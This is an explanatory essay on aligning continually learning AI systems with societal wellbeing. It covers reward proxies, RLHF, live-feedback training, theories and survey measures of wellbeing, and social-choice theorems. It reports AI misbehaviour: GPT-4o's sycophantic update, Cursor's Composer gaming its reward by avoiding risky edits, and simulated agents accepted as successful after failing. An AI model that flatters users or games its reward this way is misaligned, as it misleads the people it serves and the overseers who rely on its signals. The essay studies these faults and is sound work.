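# Keeping AI systems that learn aligned with societal wellbeing, and reviewing them after deployment

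## What it means to align a learning system with the public good

Aligning an AI system with the public good means building and maintaining it so that it serves the wellbeing of everyone it affects, including people who never use it. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, though philosophers disagree about what this consists in. Societal wellbeing is the wellbeing of all those affected, combined by some stated rule. Continual learning, which is any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from what it encounters in use, makes alignment harder because the system can come to behave differently from the version its makers examined before release.

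*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of more than one billion people a month who use standalone AI systems and more than two billion who see the AI features in Google's search.

Suppose 10 million people use an AI assistant every day for help with homework, rashes, rent disputes and family quarrels. Some of them rate its answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company retrains it on those ratings once a month. If one user in a hundred rates one answer a day, about three million ratings go into each new version. Even if the company means well and the ratings are honest, it is an open question whether the twelfth version, after a year of retraining, does the public more good than the first.

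### Objective, proxy, reward model and RLHF

An objective is what training pushes a system to maximise, whether or not it matches what the makers or the public want. The imagined assistant's objective is a high rating.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a user's thumbs-up on an AI system's answer is a proxy for whether the answer benefited the user.

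A reward model is a learned function that predicts how people would rate an output. Developers need one because nobody can rate every answer a system might give. For example, a reward model might score a soothing reply to a question about a rash at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores from a reward model, which is fitted to human judgements. The assistant drafts several replies about the rash, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

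Real systems combine many training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of those used to train ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of signals shape the model's behaviour. As Laukkonen and colleagues point out, RLHF does not favour any particular value system, and the preferences it learns from may not match any fuller idea of a flourishing life.

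A small worked case shows how directly an objective sets behaviour. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

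0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above one quarter. A model trained on this reward will therefore offer a suggestion when it has better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance, and otherwise show nothing. Had the engineers chosen 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would have been one half. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but in the simplified version there is no term for whether the code works, or for the people who will later depend on it. Acceptance is the proxy for all of that.

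### Where the worry comes from

The worry about proxies is older than any of these products. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who helped found cybernetics, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he discussed the draughts-playing programs of his day. The programs adjusted their strategy using the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction they could beat the people who had written them. Wiener concluded that a machine's makers might not understand its methods until long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be too late to be useful.

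One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's advice, still quoted today, was to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what its makers actually want, not merely an imitation of it.

Quotations of Wiener's sentence often omit its condition. He was writing about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. He did not think the power to intervene was enough. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they get no signal showing where their limbs are. The company behind the imagined assistant can restore last month's version whenever it likes, but it may not know that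 it should, because a month of ratings contains very little about how the assistant is affecting people's lives.

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next, brought the problem into everyday life. Clicks and viewing time are easy to count, but a system trained to increase them has no separate measure of whether viewers were glad they spent the time. Chatbots added a further difficulty because users rate a system that has just advised, consoled or flattered them.

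### Three ways a system changes after release

Like the imagined assistant, ChatGPT changes by retraining between releases. By May 2025, OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. For each update, engineers tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single new model. OpenAI states on a help page that it may use people's chats and saved memories to improve its models if they have left the relevant setting on, and that by default it does not train on content from Team, Enterprise or Education customers. The weights do not change during a conversation. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model that it did a good job leaves its weights as they were. If the praise affects the weights at all, it does so later, pooled with other people's.

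Learning from live feedback shortens the delay to hours. Cursor adopted it first for Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, and then for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours. The cycle is short because the method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions. The data go out of date as soon as the weights change, so the engineers must release the new version to collect more. In a comparison on live users, programmers kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

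A system with stored memory can keep notes and consult them later while its weights stay fixed. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving facts when users prompted it to. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that compiles memories from past chats without being asked. Engadget reported in June 2026, in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, that a stronger version, along with a summary that users can read and correct, was going out to paying users in the United States, with other countries and free accounts to follow. Agents can also use memory to learn a job. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes experiments on agents with frozen weights that receive feedback only after a task ends. In the weakest case, the feedback is a single bit indicating whether the final state of the database was right.

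According to the best documentation available at the end of 2026, ChatGPT changes through retraining and memory, while Cursor's narrower coding tools also learn from live feedback. For general-purpose chatbots, live learning was still mostly a research topic. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticises the practice of deploying a model as a static artefact that gains nothing from use. It proposes a repeated cycle in which the model draws lessons from its own deployment, absorbs them and goes back into service. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training directly on raw conversations, using the user's next message as evidence of how good the previous answer was. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that the laboratories are throwing away their most valuable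 data. That is too strong a criticism of OpenAI, which has trained on users' ratings, but it is true that little of what happens in deployment gets back into the weights. There is commercial pressure to change this, so live learning may well spread.

### Why one check before release does not settle the matter

Each of these routes can invalidate an earlier check. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT‑4o. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals and finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that the model had become markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI began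 a full rollback the next day. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the fault. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which helped to weaken the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not then include a test for sycophancy.

A better test would have caught that fault, but some faults develop only after testing. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small language models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, fine-tuning each model every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read users' reactions. An early version mistook polite remarks from users who had given up ("thank you for trying") for signs of success, and three of five lives collapsed after the first night's training.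 For two weeks, a more careful version kept four of five lives close to the level achieved by training on true outcomes. Most would have passed an inspection on day 14, but their performance then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work.

These experiments used very small models, simulated users and only five lives per condition, but one result is still closely relevant to the imagined assistant. On a customer-service benchmark where customers could not see whether the agent had done the task, Kongsilp found that in 80% of the attempts accepted as lessons, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. A person who asks the assistant about a rash is in much the same position as those customers.

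Jackson and colleagues offer the best argument on the other side. They observe that a model that games its reward in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done will object, and each objection serves as a bug report. In one example, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. So faults can show up during live learning, but this depends on somebody being able to see them. Programmers find out fairly soon whether code runs, but few people ever learn whether advice about a marriage was sound.

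The way people use a system also changes. OpenAI remarked after the rollback that users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year before. Tests designed around the previous year's questions would have barely covered this use. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of the product develops over time. The system may itself cause some of the change, since people who consult an assistant daily may come to want different things from it.

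Circumstances can change even when the system and its users do not. A new tenancy law, for example, can turn last year's sound advice on rent into bad advice. Wiener saw a similar problem with machines trained for war, where techniques would change so much that any experience would be obsolete before there was enough of it to learn from. The methods for checking AI systems mostly don't yet account for such changes. Many techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single, static base model, according to the abstract of a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*

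### The loop

If one check cannot settle whether a learning system is aligned with the public good, the work has to be repeated. For the imagined assistant, it is a cycle of eight steps.

1. Define wellbeing closely enough that two people could agree on whether a user's life had gone better or worse.
2. Combine the wellbeing of 10 million users, and of the people around them who never open the app, by a rule that someone is prepared to defend.
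3. Train the assistant on a signal that tracks the result better than a thumb up does.
4. Measure what months and years of use do to people, which monthly ratings cannot show.
5. Re-examine the values behind the definition, since people's values shift and the assistant may have helped to shift them.
6. Check what the assistant itself now in effect pursues, because repeated training can move this away from the stated objective.
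7. Review the findings at set intervals, through people who can require the company to act on them.
8. Correct the objective, the weights or the stored memory, or withdraw the assistant, and then look again at the definition.

The steps run at very different speeds. Retraining the assistant takes a month and Cursor's cycle takes an afternoon, while an effect on loneliness or on how children learn to write might take years to appear. Wiener thought that any two controllers on very different time scales would have serious difficulty working together, whichever was faster. In this loop, the company can retrain the system long before it gets nearly all the evidence of whether the training is doing any good.

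## How wellbeing can be defined and measured

Keeping a learning system aligned with societal wellbeing first requires deciding what it means for a person's life to go well. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself. Wealth does not count, because it is worth having only for what it brings. Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. Donating to charity may be a good act whether or not it makes the donor's own life better.

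In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into those based on pleasure, those based on satisfied desires and those based on a list of objective goods. The entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this division as standard.

The families differ on flattery. Suppose a user of the imagined assistant has written half a novel, and the opening chapters are dull. He pastes them in, mentions that he may leave his job to finish the book, and asks the assistant to tell him it is brilliant.

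### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest form, valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. An assistant built on his view would compare the total pleasure and pain that each answer leads to, and would give honesty no weight of its own. If the novelist gave up his salary after being praised and forty agents then turned the book down, months of misery would outweigh one happy evening, so the assistant should tell him the truth. If he wrote only for himself and would never show anyone the book, it should flatter him.

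The most serious objection to the view that only experience matters is a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. If only experience matters, you should accept. Nozick thought this would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. An AI assistant that invented admiring readers for a novelist, and kept up the deception until he died, would be a small version of the machine.

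Hedonists reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, because enjoyment comes from being absorbed in something else. Someone who believes that achievement matters in itself will probably enjoy life more. Hedonists can therefore explain why Nozick's experience machine repels us without conceding that we are right to refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the thought experiment.

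Another problem with Bentham's arithmetic is that it ranks the life of an oyster, which feels only very faint pleasure, above eighty years of a fulfilling human life if the oyster lives long enough. By the same reasoning, enough hours of mild amusement on a phone could outweigh almost anything else a person might have done. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, but critics have long replied that whatever makes those pleasures higher must be something other than how pleasant they are.

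### Satisfied desires

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A novelist who wants to write a good book doesn't satisfy that desire by falsely believing he has written one, so the theory avoids Nozick's objection. It owes much of its influence to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas economists can observe choices and infer preferences from them. Training AI systems on users' ratings also treats preferences as a measure of wellbeing. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that this measure can fail because people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

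How the assistant should respond to the novelist depends on which of his desires count. If only his present desires count, it should praise him, because he wants praise. But that view implausibly implies that a furious teenager who wants, for a minute, to harm himself to spite his mother would be better off doing so.

A theory that measures wellbeing by adding up satisfied desires over a whole life faces an objection from Parfit. He describes a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for more of it each morning. The drug is free and always available, and going without it causes severe suffering. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to a person's life, yet there seems to be no reason to start. This is the most worrying objection for a system that learns from its users, because an assistant could make users crave its praise, praise them every day, and count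 each time as a benefit.

One answer is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Nearly everyone would prefer not to become an addict, and the novelist presumably cares more about writing well and paying his rent than about one compliment, so the assistant should criticise the chapters. But such desires can rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia entry describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he knows nothing of life as a cook or a gardener, either of which might have suited him better. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave a test case for this version too. In the entry's telling, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass.

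A more general difficulty, which goes back to Aristotle, underlies these cases. People want to write a good novel because they think it is worth doing, and their wanting to does not make it so. If that is right, a system that has learned what people want has learned their opinions about what is good for them, and those opinions can be wrong.

### A list of goods

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Common examples are knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. An assistant built on such a list would tell the novelist that the chapters are dull, because understanding his work and having a chance to improve it are good for him. If the list also included pleasure, the assistant would have a reason to tell him gently.

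A list theory of wellbeing has to explain what belongs on the list. Perfectionists, following Aristotle, say the items are good because they develop human nature. The encyclopedia entry treats perfectionism as a version of the list theory, whereas Laukkonen and colleagues count it as a fourth family of theories.

The usual objection to list theories is that they are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which the goods on the list benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. On that view, honest criticism helps the novelist only if he comes to value it, and the assistant has to predict whether he will. Other philosophers accept that list theories are elitist but reply that they can still be true.

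For most requests, the choice of wellbeing theory makes little difference. A correct answer about a rash relieves the user, gives them what they wanted and adds to their knowledge. The theories disagree when a pleasant or wanted answer is false, which is the situation that produces sycophancy.

### What surveys measure

Governments have had to measure wellbeing even though philosophers disagree about what it is. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, issues guidelines on how to survey subjective wellbeing, meaning how people experience and evaluate their own lives. It divides this into life evaluation, affect (feelings) and eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things. These categories only partly overlap with the philosophical theories. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one part of overall wellbeing, which also includes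 income, health, safety and social connections.

Life satisfaction is the most widely used measure. An interviewer asks people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting this data in national surveys. The question is cheap to ask and covers everything in a person's life, including things no researcher thought to list. But it is poor at detecting small or passing changes, and the answer depends on what people compare their lives with. The UK Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* describes the answer as partly a judgement of one's life against one's aspirations and other people's achievements. If the assistant persuaded the novelist that he deserved fame, his score could fall even though nothing else in his life had changed.

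A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories identifying wellbeing with life satisfaction are really theories about desires for one's life as a whole, even though the life satisfaction question sounds like a measure of happiness. If so, they share the problem of the orphan monk, who has known only monastery life and might well rate his life 9 out of 10 even if he would be better off outside.

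Momentary mood is closer to what hedonists care about. The OECD recommends asking about feelings over 24 hours or less, because people misremember longer periods, and asking about positive and negative feelings separately, because a day can bring plenty of both. HM Treasury suggests momentary measures for passing events such as a trip to the cinema, and life satisfaction for lasting changes such as noise or flooding. Mood varies with the season and the day of the week, so surveys need large samples. A worse fault for judging an assistant is that researchers who asked the novelist how he felt on the evening he was flattered would record the flattery as a success.

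Flourishing scales are designed to cover more of life. Laukkonen and colleagues list the areas included in current research: physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. Researchers typically ask one or two questions about each area and average the answers. The separate questions catch losses that a single question would miss, but the average can hide them. If a year with the assistant raised a user's sense of purpose by one point and lowered the quality of her friendships by one point, her overall score would not change. Weighting the areas equally is also a choice about how much each one matters. Laukkonen and colleagues note that these areas do not reliably rise and fall together, and that people trade them off differently at different stages of life.

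The 2025 edition of the OECD's guidelines has a short core set of questions as a minimum. According to the OECD's summary, the set has a question on life satisfaction, one on whether the things people do in life are worthwhile, and a new one on pain. People give higher scores on average by telephone than face to face, and recent studies find lower scores online, though the gap may be small. Under the guidelines, wellbeing questions should not come straight after questions about income or politics, and nobody may answer for anyone else. By that last rule, a company could not treat a model's guess at users' moods, based on their messages, as a measurement of their wellbeing.

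### Why the same answer can mean different things

People adapt to bad conditions. Suppose a woman cares for her father at home and has talked mostly to an AI assistant for two years. In a survey at the start she rates her life at 4, and later she rates it at 6, although she has lost touch with her friends. She may feel better, in which case a hedonist should count the improvement. Or she may feel the same as before but expect less, and so give the same feeling a higher rating. The survey cannot separate these possibilities, and an objective list theorist would say that she has lost something either way. Adaptation is a particular problem for a system in daily use, because any harm it does may develop slowly enough for people to lower their expectations as it happens.

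People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. This matters less when researchers follow the same people over time or randomly assign large groups, because stable answering habits then mostly cancel out. It matters more when they compare two countries, or compare the assistant's users with people who chose not to use it.

The steps on a wellbeing scale may not be equal, even for a single person. HM Treasury notes that studies typically assume that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everybody. Suppose an AI assistant moves one user from 3 to 4 and another from 8 to 7. Under these assumptions, the net effect is zero. If a step near the bottom of the scale is worth twice as much as one near the top, the net effect is a gain. The OECD prefers numbered scales partly because they encourage people to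 treat the steps as equal, but nobody can check directly that people do so.

Culture affects both how people answer survey questions and which questions researchers ask. Verbal labels such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently, which is another reason to use numbers. The choice of questions is a deeper worry. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, an OECD working paper by Smith, Frieling and colleagues, reviews concerns that research has concentrated on groups from wealthier countries that do not represent the world. The OECD has since added experimental questions on balance and harmony in life, connection to future generations and emotional ties to nature. A company that measured only personal satisfaction could miss the harms that people in some places would consider most important, such as weakened family obligations.

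### A loss too small to notice

These measures have real faults, but they make it possible to see effects that no individual could report. The WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, lets analysts multiply a small effect by a large population. Suppose a year of using the assistant lowers its 10 million users' life satisfaction by an average of 0.02 points:

0.02 points × 10,000,000 people × 1 year = 200,000 WELLBYs.

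HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a low estimate of £10,000 and a high one of £16,000. The loss therefore comes to

200,000 × £13,000 = £2.6 billion,

or between £2.0 billion and £3.2 billion over the Treasury's range. Per user it is £260.

The official value appears not to have changed by mid-2026. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the latest figure. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked that June whether the guidance would be updated, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 version and announced no replacement. Prices have risen since 2019, and a briefing on work by Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gives a value of £15,920 in 2024 prices, which would put the loss at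 about £3.2 billion.

Nobody would notice a fall of 0.02 points in their own life. A study that the Treasury cites estimated that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point, roughly 25 times as much. People also couldn't report a fall of 0.02, because the survey accepts only whole numbers. An average fall of that size could come from one user in fifty answering a point lower while everyone else's answers stayed the same. The WELLBY total would therefore be the same whether 10 million people were each very slightly worse off or 200,000 of them had each lost a full point. As the What Works Centre for Wellbeing (2020) explains, adding up in this way counts every person equally and every point as equally valuable, and the choice of a rule for combining people's wellbeing needs its own defence.

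The loss would also be hard to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.02 points at the usual 5% significance level. The OECD suggests a sample of 5,000 or more for an ordinary survey. A small difference between online and telephone answers could easily hide the effect or produce a false one.

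The £2.6 billion figure should be treated with caution. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* sets the low end of its value for life satisfaction to fit the value the government already placed on a year of healthy life, and takes the high end from research on what people would pay for changes in life satisfaction. The value is meant for appraising effects on UK residents, so the sum above treats all 10 million users as UK residents. More importantly, according to the guidance, estimates of marginal changes in life satisfaction are less certain, and 0.02 points is a very small change. The figure estimates the loss if the fall were real, and is not evidence that any assistant has caused one.

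### From measurement to design: IEEE 7010 and Positive Alignment

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, applied this kind of measurement to AI in 2020. Its recommended practice 7010 describes how makers of autonomous and intelligent systems can assess the effects of those systems on human wellbeing. Makers identify the people a system may affect, including people who do not use it, choose indicators from areas such as life satisfaction, feelings, community, work and the environment, collect data, and repeat the process over the system's life. The practice is voluntary, and it provides a method of assessment rather than a training objective, so a company that followed it and found that its assistant was making people lonelier would still have to work out what to change in the training.

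Laukkonen and colleagues want wellbeing to shape AI training. They define positive alignment as developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. They argue that most alignment research focuses on what systems should avoid, and that a model can satisfy every safety rule and still subtly harm people over years of use. They compare positive alignment to medicine, where doctors promote health as well as prevent disease.

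Laukkonen and colleagues treat different theories of wellbeing as descriptions of parts of a single process, in which virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching those goals brings satisfaction and happiness. A system trained towards a single proxy such as happiness or productivity may distort the life it is meant to improve, since a good life can include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering. A novelist, for example, may need a bad month to become a better writer. They therefore want systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life and reason about the trade-offs between them. One technical option they discuss is training separate reward models for traits such as honesty and helpfulness, instead of combining everything into one score.

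This is a sensible response to the faults of any single measure, but it does not remove the need to choose, because the assistant can send the novelist only one reply. If criticism scores higher on honesty and praise scores higher on comfort, some rule has to decide between them, and that rule is in effect a weighting, even if nobody wrote it down. Laukkonen and colleagues accept part of this, writing that designing an AI system is inescapably a moral choice where values are fundamentally opposed. They present their proposal as a research agenda, not a full solution. They also acknowledge that current tests, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, mostly score a model's answers to single questions, which measures how well it talks about flourishing but gives little evidence of whether anyone flourishes.

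### Paternalism, and users who choose what harms them

Laukkonen and colleagues take seriously the objection that a system designed to make people flourish is paternalistic. Such a system could carry hidden assumptions about how to live, push its users towards a narrow set of values, and present this as benevolence. If it had 10 million users, it would spread one company's idea of a good life very widely.

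The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone can believe that reading is better for people than television and also believe that nobody may interfere with what they watch. This defends someone who only holds such a belief, but a company that trains an assistant on its own list of what is good for people has begun to act on its beliefs.

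Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users should author their own goals. They distinguish guidance a user has consented to from goals somebody else defines or enforces. A client who hires a lawyer wants the lawyer's judgement but still makes the final decision. Similarly, one user could authorise the assistant to hold them to their long-term aims, while another could choose a version that simply follows instructions.

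The reply works well when people are in conflict with themselves. Suppose a man asks the assistant to help him stop gambling and then, at one in the morning, asks for the odds on a race. If the assistant reminds him of his earlier request, it is enforcing his own goal. A problem remains if he cancels the arrangement five minutes later. But if he had agreed beforehand that any cancellation would take effect only after a day, the delay would also be his own choice.

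User authorship works badly as a guide when the harmful goal is settled. A woman with anorexia may want to eat dangerously little, and may organise her life around that aim for years. Helping her would make user authorship a reason to assist in serious harm, while refusing would mean that somebody else limits what she may author. If the company justified the refusal by what she would want if she were well and fully informed, it would be relying on its own judgement of what is good for her while describing that judgement as hers. As the encyclopedia entry observes, a theory on which people benefit from getting what they do not actually want, merely because they would want it if informed, is really an objective list theory.

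So the reply fails in this case unless it includes a minimum standard that users cannot remove. Laukkonen and colleagues come close to conceding this when they require systems to remain safe and reject the idea that systems should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate. They leave open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to set the standard. A minimum standard is still paternalism, but of a limited and familiar kind. Doctors, for example, pursue their patients' goals within limits that the patients did not choose. The objection becomes weaker as the limits become narrower and more public.

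Flattery is an easier case than self-starvation, because telling the truth does not restrict anyone. The novelist can still resign from his job after reading the criticism. If he asks the assistant only to cheer him on, it can encourage him to keep writing without claiming that the chapters are brilliant. Users who never write down any goals are a harder problem, and there will be many of them. How much the assistant flatters them depends on the company's default settings, which are hardly the users' own goals if they have never seen them.

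## Combining the wellbeing of many people into one objective

A company that has decided what makes one person's life go well still has to decide what to do when it can help one person only by making another worse off. The imagined assistant uses the same model for all 10 million users, so a change to its behavior reaches all of them. Suppose the company trains it to give longer warnings about medicines. A careless reader may avoid an overdose, but a nurse who asks it forty questions a shift loses ten minutes. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much weight the company gives to each of them.

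If the company never states a rule for this, its training method determines the rule, and it is one few people would defend. When the company retrains on pooled thumbs up and thumbs down, each rating counts once, so a person who rates ten answers a day has ten times the influence of a person who rates one. Only one user in a hundred rates anything, so the other 99 have no influence, and neither do people who have never opened the app.

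### Three rules and three winners

Suppose the company can choose between three policies for the assistant, and each would leave three groups of the public at different levels of wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Policy | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 5 | 2 | **6.50** | 6.05 | 2 |
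| Y | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.40 | **6.32** | 4 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | **6** |

The weighted average multiplies each group's level by its share of the public and adds the results. For X this gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, the highest of the three. This is the utilitarian rule, which totals in WELLBYs also use. Out of every ten people, a move from Y to X gives six people one point each, takes one point each from three, and takes two points from the person who was already worst off. The net gain is one point, so X ranks above Y under this rule.

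The weighted geometric mean multiplies the levels together, each raised to the power of its group's share. For Y this is 7^0.6 × 6^0.3 × 4^0.1, or about 6.32. The rule responds to proportional changes, so raising someone from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else from 4 to 8. It therefore favours the badly off without ignoring everybody else. However, it needs a scale with a true zero, which survey answers probably lack. If one person answered 0, the product would be zero however well everyone else was doing.

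Under the worst-off rule, only the lowest level of wellbeing matters, so Z wins. People associate this rule with Rawls, although he applied his own version to income and opportunities. The usual objection is that the rule ignores how many people gain or lose. It would take a point from each of 9,999,999 users to give the worst-off user a tenth of a point, as long as nobody else fell below that user.

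All three rules use the same measurements, so better measurement would not settle which policy to choose. (A similar choice arises within a single life, when a person wants different things at different times.)

### Arrow's theorem

These rules need wellbeing levels that can be compared between people. AI companies mostly collect less informative data, recording only which of two answers a person prefers. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a result about rules that use only people's rankings.

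Arrow considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. He required that if everyone ranks one option above another, the group ranking does the same, and that the group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two. He proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranking follows one person's preferences whatever anyone else wants.

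Majority voting can fail to combine people's rankings into one overall ranking. For example, a third of people might rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no overall ranking agrees with all three majorities.

A reward model fitted to comparisons gives every answer a single score, and scores always form a ranking. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that, unless the model always follows one person's preferences, it must break one of Arrow's other conditions for some patterns of disagreement. The average, the geometric mean and the worst-off rule escape the theorem because they compare wellbeing between people. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape it if one person's strength of feeling cannot be compared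 with another's. The theorem does not imply that combining people's interests is hopeless or that all rules are equally bad. An assistant also does not always need one ranking for everyone, since it can give blunt criticism to one writer and gentle criticism to another.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result in 1955. He assumed that each person chooses between risky prospects by maximising expected utility, the average of the scores given to the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. He also assumed that society should choose in the same way, and that it should be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. From these assumptions he proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities.

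This matters for AI training because reinforcement learning already maximises an expected score. Developers who accept that approach and also want to respect unanimous preferences must use a weighted sum, so they can only disagree about the weights. The worst-off rule is not a weighted sum, so anyone who adopts it has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond gave one reason to do so in 1967. If two people need the same indivisible treatment, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, but a society that maximises expected utility and is indifferent about who gets it has no reason to toss the coin.

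Harsanyi's theorem does not show that X is the right policy. Its utilities describe how people choose under risk, and they need not match scores on a wellbeing scale. If everyone's utility were the logarithm of their wellbeing, an equally weighted sum of utilities would rank policies by the geometric mean of wellbeing, and so would favour Y. The theorem also does not specify the weights, and in its basic form some people's weights can be zero. It assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people disagree sharply about what AI systems are likely to do.

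### What training on comparisons does with disagreement

Fitting a reward model to comparisons does not produce Harsanyi's sum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what it produces instead when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

The standard method assumes that each answer has a single true score *u*, and that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

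e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

Training adjusts the scores until these predicted probabilities fit the data as well as possible. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted rate of winning against the others equals its actual rate. A higher score means a higher predicted rate, so the model ranks answers by how often they win, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. This result is exact when the data are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to come up, and the model can give any answer any score.

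Suppose members of the public compare policies X, Y and Z, each preferring whichever is better for them. The largest group prefers X to both of the others. The middle group is equally well off under Y and Z, so its votes between those two split evenly. The average winning rates are

X: (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.600
Y: (0.40 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.575
Z: (0.40 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.325

and X wins. Now suppose that X would leave the smallest group at 0 instead of 2. The average wellbeing under X falls to 6.3, below Y's 6.4, but nobody's preference between any two policies changes, so the reward model still puts X first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover which option has the highest average utility.

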